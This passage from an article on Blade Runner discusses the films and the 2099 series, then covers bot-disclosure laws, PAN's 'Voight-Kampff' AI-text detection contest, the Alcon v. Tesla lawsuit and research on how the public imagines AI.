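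Dick had raised the same doubt about Deckard but resolved it. In the novel, Deckard has Phil Resch read the dials while he imagines killing a female android, and the needles show that he feels empathy for her. He is human, and his trouble is that he has to go on killing creatures he pities. If the film's Deckard is a replicant, the plot becomes neater, with one slave sent to kill others, but it loses the contrast that Dick and Fancher both cared about, between a human who has grown cold and a compassionate machine. It also weakens the scene in which Batty pulls Deckard off the ledge, because Batty is then unknowingly saving another replicant instead of showing mercy to one of the kind that enslaved him.

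### *Blade Runner 2049*

Denis Villeneuve's 2017 sequel is set thirty years later. Its hero, K, played by Ryan Gosling, knows he is a replicant and hunts older replicants for the Los Angeles police. Tyrell's company has collapsed, and the industrialist Niander Wallace now makes models that obey.

After each job K takes a baseline test. He sits alone in a white room while a voice fires phrases and intimate questions at him, such as what it is like to hold the hand of someone he loves, and he must immediately reply with set words and show no feeling. Snyder (2026), in *From Humans Chasing Replicants to Replicants Chasing Humans*, says the test calibrates a replicant's mental stability. Unlike Deckard's Voight-Kampff test, which checked for missing emotion, it checks for emotion a replicant should not have, because one who is upset may stop obeying. A replicant who fails is supposed to be retired,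 so K's survival depends on the obedience that Dick disliked in his Vancouver speech. K passes the first time and earns a bonus. The second time he fails badly, but his lieutenant gives him two days to recover instead of having him retired.

K is disturbed by a box of Rachael's bones, which show that she died giving birth, something nobody thought a replicant could do. K's lieutenant wants the child dead because the news would start a war. Wallace wants the secret so that he can breed workers faster than he can build them, and an underground movement of replicants thinks the birth proves that they are more than property. All of them treat birth as what makes someone a person. Peoples told Van Hise that he had wondered while writing the first film whether being born from a womb was the definition of a person, but Dick thought being born that way made no difference.

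K begins to think that he is the child. He remembers hiding a wooden horse as a boy, and he finds it in the same place. The memory is real, but it belongs to Rachael's daughter, who designs memories for replicants. K was manufactured after all. The underground wants him to kill Deckard, who could lead Wallace to them, but K rescues him, takes Deckard to his daughter and lies down wounded in the snow. By then he has disobeyed the police, Wallace and the rebels. The plot therefore ends up consistent with Dick's view, since K's best act does not depend on whether he was born or manufactured.

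Joi, K's companion at home, is a hologram, a mass-market product that Wallace's company advertises as everything its customers want to see and hear. She tells K that he is special, names him Joe, and asks him to move her into a portable device so that she can leave the flat with him, although this means she will die if it breaks. One of Wallace's agents crushes the device as Joi is telling K that she loves him. Later a giant advertisement for the same product leans down to K in the street and calls him Joe. He cannot know whether Joi cared for him or did what he had paid for, and nobody in the film has a test for this. Dick's humans ask the same question about androids, but K is himself artificial and has to ask it about something more artificial than he is.

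Critics liked the film, and it won Academy Awards for cinematography and visual effects. Bria (2026), in *Blade Runner 2099 Review*, still calls it "a masterwork in its own right". But it took about $260 million to $280 million worldwide, a disappointing return on a production budget of at least $150 million. The first film had also disappointed at the box office.

### *Blade Runner 2099*

The next instalment was a television series, *Blade Runner 2099*, created by Silka Luisa. Prime Video released all eight episodes on 25 November 2026. Dick's daughter Isa Dick Hackett and Scott are among the executive producers. Prime Video's *Whatever You Can Build, You Can Destroy* (2026), the press release for the final trailer, gives the premise: fifty years after *Blade Runner 2049*, a human fugitive called Cora (Hunter Schafer) passes herself off as a blade runner and has to work with Olwen (Michelle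 Yeoh), a replicant days from death.

In the series *Blade Runner 2099*, replicants run Los Angeles and humans are the underclass. According to Tallerico (2026), in *Blade Runner 2099 review*, the replicants hunt humans, whom they consider too emotional, and have taken the title of blade runner from their former oppressors. Two women are looking for a saved memory that could change the future of both groups. The approaching death of one character, Olwen, brings back the fixed lifespan of the 1982 film, and Tallerico thought the series was at its best on the idea that technology cannot reproduce our awareness of mortality.

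He was otherwise disappointed. He argued that the writers had a chance to rework Dick's ideas at a time when people understand the promise and danger of AI far better than they did in 1968 or 1982, but went back to the originals. He called the result "something a Replicant might have written". Berman (2026), in *Beneath Its Brilliant Surface, Blade Runner 2099 Lacks a Human Soul*, thought the larger franchise had the same problem.

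Other reviewers were kinder. Two days before the premiere, the series had a score of 69% on Rotten Tomatoes, where Campbell (2026) collected their verdicts in *Blade Runner 2099 First Reviews*. Andrew Webster of *The Verge* found the series as slow and methodical as the films and just as interested in moral ambiguity. Cheryl Eddy of io9 welcomed it as a new chapter in the franchise's long inquiry into what it means to have a soul. Alison Herman of *Variety* wrote that it put "a fresh and compelling face on some familiar ideas". Bria thought it was the best science-fiction show in years.

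Siddhant Adlakha made the most specific criticism of the series' artificial people in the A.V. Club's *Blade Runner 2099 is an inferior replica* (2026). He described a shop where replicants pay to wear pregnancy suits to feel what their bodies cannot do, and he noticed that Cora has to "pass" as a replicant. He saw the start of a commentary on transgender experience, or at least on minds and bodies, which the series soon drops. According to on-screen text, humans are now the underclass, but Adlakha saw little evidence of this beyond crowded apartment blocks, and he never saw the rebellion that the all-replicant police are supposed to be putting down. A city where replicants have won and become the hunters is a good setting for Dick's worry that victors come to resemble the enemy they beat, but by Adlakha's account the writers focused on swapping the two sides' positions and did not pursue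 it.

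## Blade Runner in public debate about AI

In July 2017, three months before *Blade Runner 2049* opened, the American law professor Tim Wu published an opinion article in *The New York Times* called "Please Prove You're Not a Robot". He was worried about automated accounts that spread propaganda, bought up theatre tickets and flooded a government consultation with comments. He proposed a "Blade Runner" law that would forbid programs from posing as humans.

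Wu took the name from the film, but the idea was older. Two years earlier, the computer scientist Toby Walsh had called for a "Turing Red Flag" law that would require an autonomous system to identify itself at the start of any interaction. He was thinking of the Victorian rule that a person with a red flag must walk in front of a motor vehicle.

The name also fits the film rather loosely. Nobody in *Blade Runner* asks replicants to declare themselves, and Rachael could not obey a disclosure law, because she does not know what she is. The film makes its audience sympathize with the replicants in hiding, whereas Wu's bots are tools that people use to deceive the public.

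### California's bot law and its successors

Commentators soon applied Wu's label to a California bill, SB 1001, officially titled "Bots: disclosure". The governor approved it on 28 September 2018, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1001* (2018), and it took effect the following July.

California's law is much narrower than what Wu proposed. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as published by Public.Law, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California only when the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The user must also be doing this to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message, and to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable. A program that posed as a person without trying to sell anything or influence a vote would break Wu's proposed law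 but not California's.

The law's definition of a bot is also narrow. *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), by the law firm Akin Gump, quotes it as an automated account whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". An account that a person runs with a lot of automated help may therefore fall outside it. The law also exempts companies that provide online platforms.

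The best-known legal criticism of such rules is *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), by Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo. They argued that even a seemingly mild duty to disclose raises serious problems under the US First Amendment, which protects free speech. A person wrote or set up the bot, so an order to label it compels that person to speak. Some bots are also works of art or satire, and a label can spoil them. Lamo and Calo were more worried about enforcement. A person accused of being a bot may have to give up anonymity, which American law protects, to disprove the accusation, and people could make such accusations just to silence opponents. They preferred rules aimed at particular harms.

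SB 1001 largely answers the first objection. Its intent requirement excludes nearly all art and satire, and American courts have long let governments require factual disclosures in advertising. The second objection is harder to answer, especially for election messages, where anonymity has its strongest protection. Exempting the platforms helps, because they then have no legal reason to unmask or remove doubtful accounts in bulk. But the platforms are best placed to find undeclared bots, so the exemption makes the law harder to enforce.

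AB 410, a bill to rewrite the law, failed in 2025. The state Assembly passed it, but a Senate committee held it on 29 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). California passed a separate law that year, SB 243, for companion chatbots, the nearest real products to Joi. Since 1 January 2026, operators have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI whenever a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human. SB 243 does not require proof that the operator meant to deceive users.

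The European Union's rule comes closest to Wu's. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not depend on a sale, a vote or an intention to mislead, and it falls on the provider of the system, whereas SB 1001 applies to whoever uses the bot. The European duty does not cover cases where the fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person, or some systems that the law authorizes for fighting crime. *Blade Runner*'s only documented contribution to this body of law is a nickname, and neither text mentions the film.

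### Researchers' "Voight-Kampff" task

Catching people who break a disclosure law requires a way to recognize machine-written text. Researchers at PAN, a workshop series that has run contests in the analysis of writing style since 2007, named a contest in this field after Deckard's test. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes the current round of "Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection". The organizers started the contest in 2024, to follow a long series on whether two texts have the same author. They credit the name to the 1982 film and call the fictional machine "polygraph-like".

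Entrants submit software that reads a text, decides whether a human or an AI wrote it, and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The texts include essays, news and fiction. According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, the organizers complicated the 2026 contest by instructing the language models to change their style.

The contest has had two opposing sides from the beginning. In their overview of the 2024 round, Wiegmann, Karlgren and colleagues call them builders and breakers. The builders write detectors, and the breakers, from a partner workshop called ELOQUENT, supply AI-written texts to defeat those detectors. The researchers present this as part of the contest's "fictional inspiration". The comparison is fair, since Tyrell acts as a breaker when he has Deckard test Rachael without telling him that she is a replicant.

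The PAN contest reports separately how often a detector mistakes human writing for machine writing and how often it makes the opposite mistake. The first kind of mistake comes up in Dick's novel, in a warning that some psychiatric patients would fail the test and be killed as a result. PAN also uses a measure called C@1, which gives a detector partial credit for leaving a hard case undecided, as Deckard had to do with Luba Luft.

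*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a paper on one team's entries, shows how a detector can fail on unfamiliar material. In another of that year's contests, on written step-by-step reasoning, the team had used features typical of particular AI models. These features separated human from machine text well in training but never appeared in texts from a new subject area, where measures of vocabulary and compressibility still worked. For the Voight-Kampff task, the team therefore used 44 features that do not depend on any one model or genre, such as how often a writer repeats words, even though this gave weaker results in training. Bevendorff and colleagues likewise say that detection remains difficult across different kinds of text and when a model disguises its style.

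A PAN detector examines a finished text and does not measure its author's empathy, whereas Deckard questions a suspect and watches for an involuntary reaction. The detector would clear a cruel letter written by a human and flag a kind one written by a machine, and by Dick's standard both verdicts could be wrong about who deserves to be called human. Deckard's questions would not work on a chatbot, because a language model has learned from human writing how people express disgust at a dish of boiled dog, and it has no pupils or blushing skin to contradict its answer. The researchers borrowed the fictional test's name and its purpose of unmasking an impostor, but their method comes from the study of authorship.

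### *Alcon Entertainment v. Tesla*

Elon Musk cited Blade Runner on 10 October 2024, when Tesla unveiled its robotaxi, the Cybercab, at a live-streamed event on a Warner Bros. studio lot in Burbank. He showed a picture of a man in a long coat facing a ruined city, with the words "Not This" in the sky. "I love Blade Runner, but I don't know if we want that future," he told the audience, according to Tech.co's *Blade Runner 2049 Team Sues Tesla for Copyright Infringement*.

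Alcon Entertainment, which owns the copyright in *Blade Runner 2049*, sued that month, saying the picture imitated the scenes in which K explores an abandoned Las Vegas. Tesla had asked to use imagery from the film and Alcon had refused, about five hours before the event by Alcon's account. ABC News' *'Blade Runner 2049' producers sue Elon Musk and Tesla over AI image* reports Alcon's allegation that Tesla then used artificial intelligence to "do it all anyway". Alcon asked for damages, and *Musk used 'Blade Runner' imagery at Tesla event despite being denied permission* (Seipel, 2024) reports that it also sought a ban on distributing the disputed material. Alcon also sued Warner Bros. Discovery, whose studio had distributed the film in the United States and had a licensing agreement with Tesla for the event.

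The case moved slowly because Alcon had to rewrite its complaint three times. In April 2025 the judge rejected the trademark claims. The Reuters report *Tesla, Warner Bros fend off some claims in 'Blade Runner 2049' ad*, carried by iTiger, gives two of his reasons: Musk had named only the original *Blade Runner*, and Tesla sells cars and Alcon does not. The judge let the copyright claim against Tesla continue but dismissed the one against Warner Bros. The legal news service MLex reported that he ordered all three companies to discuss a settlement.

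The parties did not settle then. On 11 September 2025 the judge dismissed several claims from the next version of Alcon's complaint, including those that held Warner Bros. Discovery responsible for Tesla's use of the pictures, according to Gizmodo's *The Tesla Blade Runner 2049 AI Lawsuit Just Hit an Interesting Snag*. He also complained that the document was 96 pages long and showed a "proclivity towards overdoing things", according to the legal news service Law360. Alcon filed a third amended complaint, and in December Tesla and Musk again asked him to dismiss it.

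In February 2026 the judge refused to dismiss Alcon's copyright claim against Tesla. The law firm Loeb & Loeb summarizes his reasoning in *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Tesla argued that the picture it showed was not similar enough to the film to infringe its copyright, and that any copying done to make a new and different picture did not count as infringement. The judge said Alcon was complaining about two acts: showing the finished picture, and copying the original still, or even the whole film, to generate it. Comparing the two pictures could not settle the second complaint. He found the allegation of copying plausible because Tesla had received a high-resolution copy of the still and because Musk owns or controls xAI, the company behind the image generator Grok. He added that copyright decisions from before the current AI boom might be of limited use.

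Tesla also argued this was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. The judge thought it was too early to decide, partly because the court needed facts about harm to Alcon's market. Alcon said car brands bid to be associated with the film, and that it had been discussing an exclusive deal with one for a television series.

The ruling allows Alcon to try to prove its copying claim against Tesla, but does not decide whether Tesla copied anything. The defendants have since added a First Amendment defence, which they list ahead of fair use, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. In November 2026 Alcon settled with Warner Bros. Discovery on undisclosed terms, according to Zazoom's *Alcon raggiunge un accordo con Warner Bros Discovery sulla causa contro Tesla* (2026), which draws on an account in *The Hollywood Reporter*. The claim against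 Tesla and Musk continues.

The lawsuit may matter a good deal for AI companies that copy films to produce pictures, but any image that somebody had refused to license could have raised the same question. Musk's presentation is better evidence of what the films mean to the public. He was selling a self-driving car, and he used *Blade Runner* to represent a ruined world without mentioning artificial people. He evidently expected the audience to recognize that world from one picture and a few words.

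### How far the films have shaped public ideas

There are few measurements of the films' influence. In 2004 *The Guardian* asked 60 scientists to choose the best science-fiction film. They ranked *Blade Runner* first, Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* second, and the first two *Terminator* films lower. The poll shows that a small group of scientists admired *Blade Runner*, but the newspaper did not ask whether the film had affected their work or their picture of AI.

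Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal study how different cultures imagine intelligent machines. Their *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) draws on some 300 works to identify four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope for long life is paired with the fear of losing our humanity, ease with becoming obsolete, gratification with growing alienated from one another, and dominance over others with facing an uprising. *Scary Robots* (2019), written with Kate Coughlan, surveyed a representative sample of the British public about these eight stories. Respondents knew the stories about automation best, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Only two of the eight, easier lives and longer ones, caused more excitement than concern.

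*The Terminator* fits this scheme easily, as a story of uprising, and *2001*, in which a ship's computer kills most of its crew, fits to some extent. *Blade Runner* fits less well. Its replicants rebel, but the film is mainly about how people treat them, while all eight stories are about what machines might do for people or to them. The survey therefore cannot show whether the public has absorbed the film's main concern. It is better evidence of how widely stories like *The Terminator* have spread, though respondents may have encountered such stories elsewhere.

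A quarter of the respondents thought that AI meant robots. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had warned about this confusion in *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter* (2018). It argued that popular stories focus too much on humanlike machines and draw attention away from the forms AI really takes. The replicants are an extreme case. Each has a grown body and a single life, and Batty's last speech is moving because his memories will disappear when he dies. A company can run thousands of copies of a language model at once and restore it from a backup. Batty is therefore a misleading guide to most practical questions about software, including what it means to switch it off.

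The defence of the films is that they are more accurate about people than about machines. A user who grows attached to a chatbot is much like K with Joi, who is software and has no body to mislead anyone. Dick had called the android a metaphor for a kind of human being. This defence is good for *Blade Runner 2049* but weaker for the 1982 film, whose audience sees actors with human faces and is bound to conclude that the replicants are conscious.

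Those faces are nearly all white. Cave and Dihal's *The Whiteness of AI* (2020) argued that film-makers, designers of robots and voice assistants, and publishers of stock pictures mostly imagine intelligent machines as white. They thought this was partly because white people in Europe and North America treat their own colour as the default, and partly because these societies have long associated intelligence, professional competence and power with whiteness, and so imagine machines with those qualities as white. They feared that such pictures would hide existing racial inequality in the technology and leave people of colour out of the imagined future.

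The 1982 film supports their point about casting. White actors play the runaway slaves, while a largely Asian street population serves as background. Their general explanation doesn't fully account for Batty, however. Dick liked Rutger Hauer for the part because he looked like the Nazis' ideal man, so Dick saw Batty's whiteness as a sign of menace. That reason doesn't explain the casting of white actors as Pris, Zhora, Leon or Rachael. *Blade Runner 2099* departs from the pattern by casting Michelle Yeoh, a Malaysian actress of Chinese descent, as its leading replicant.
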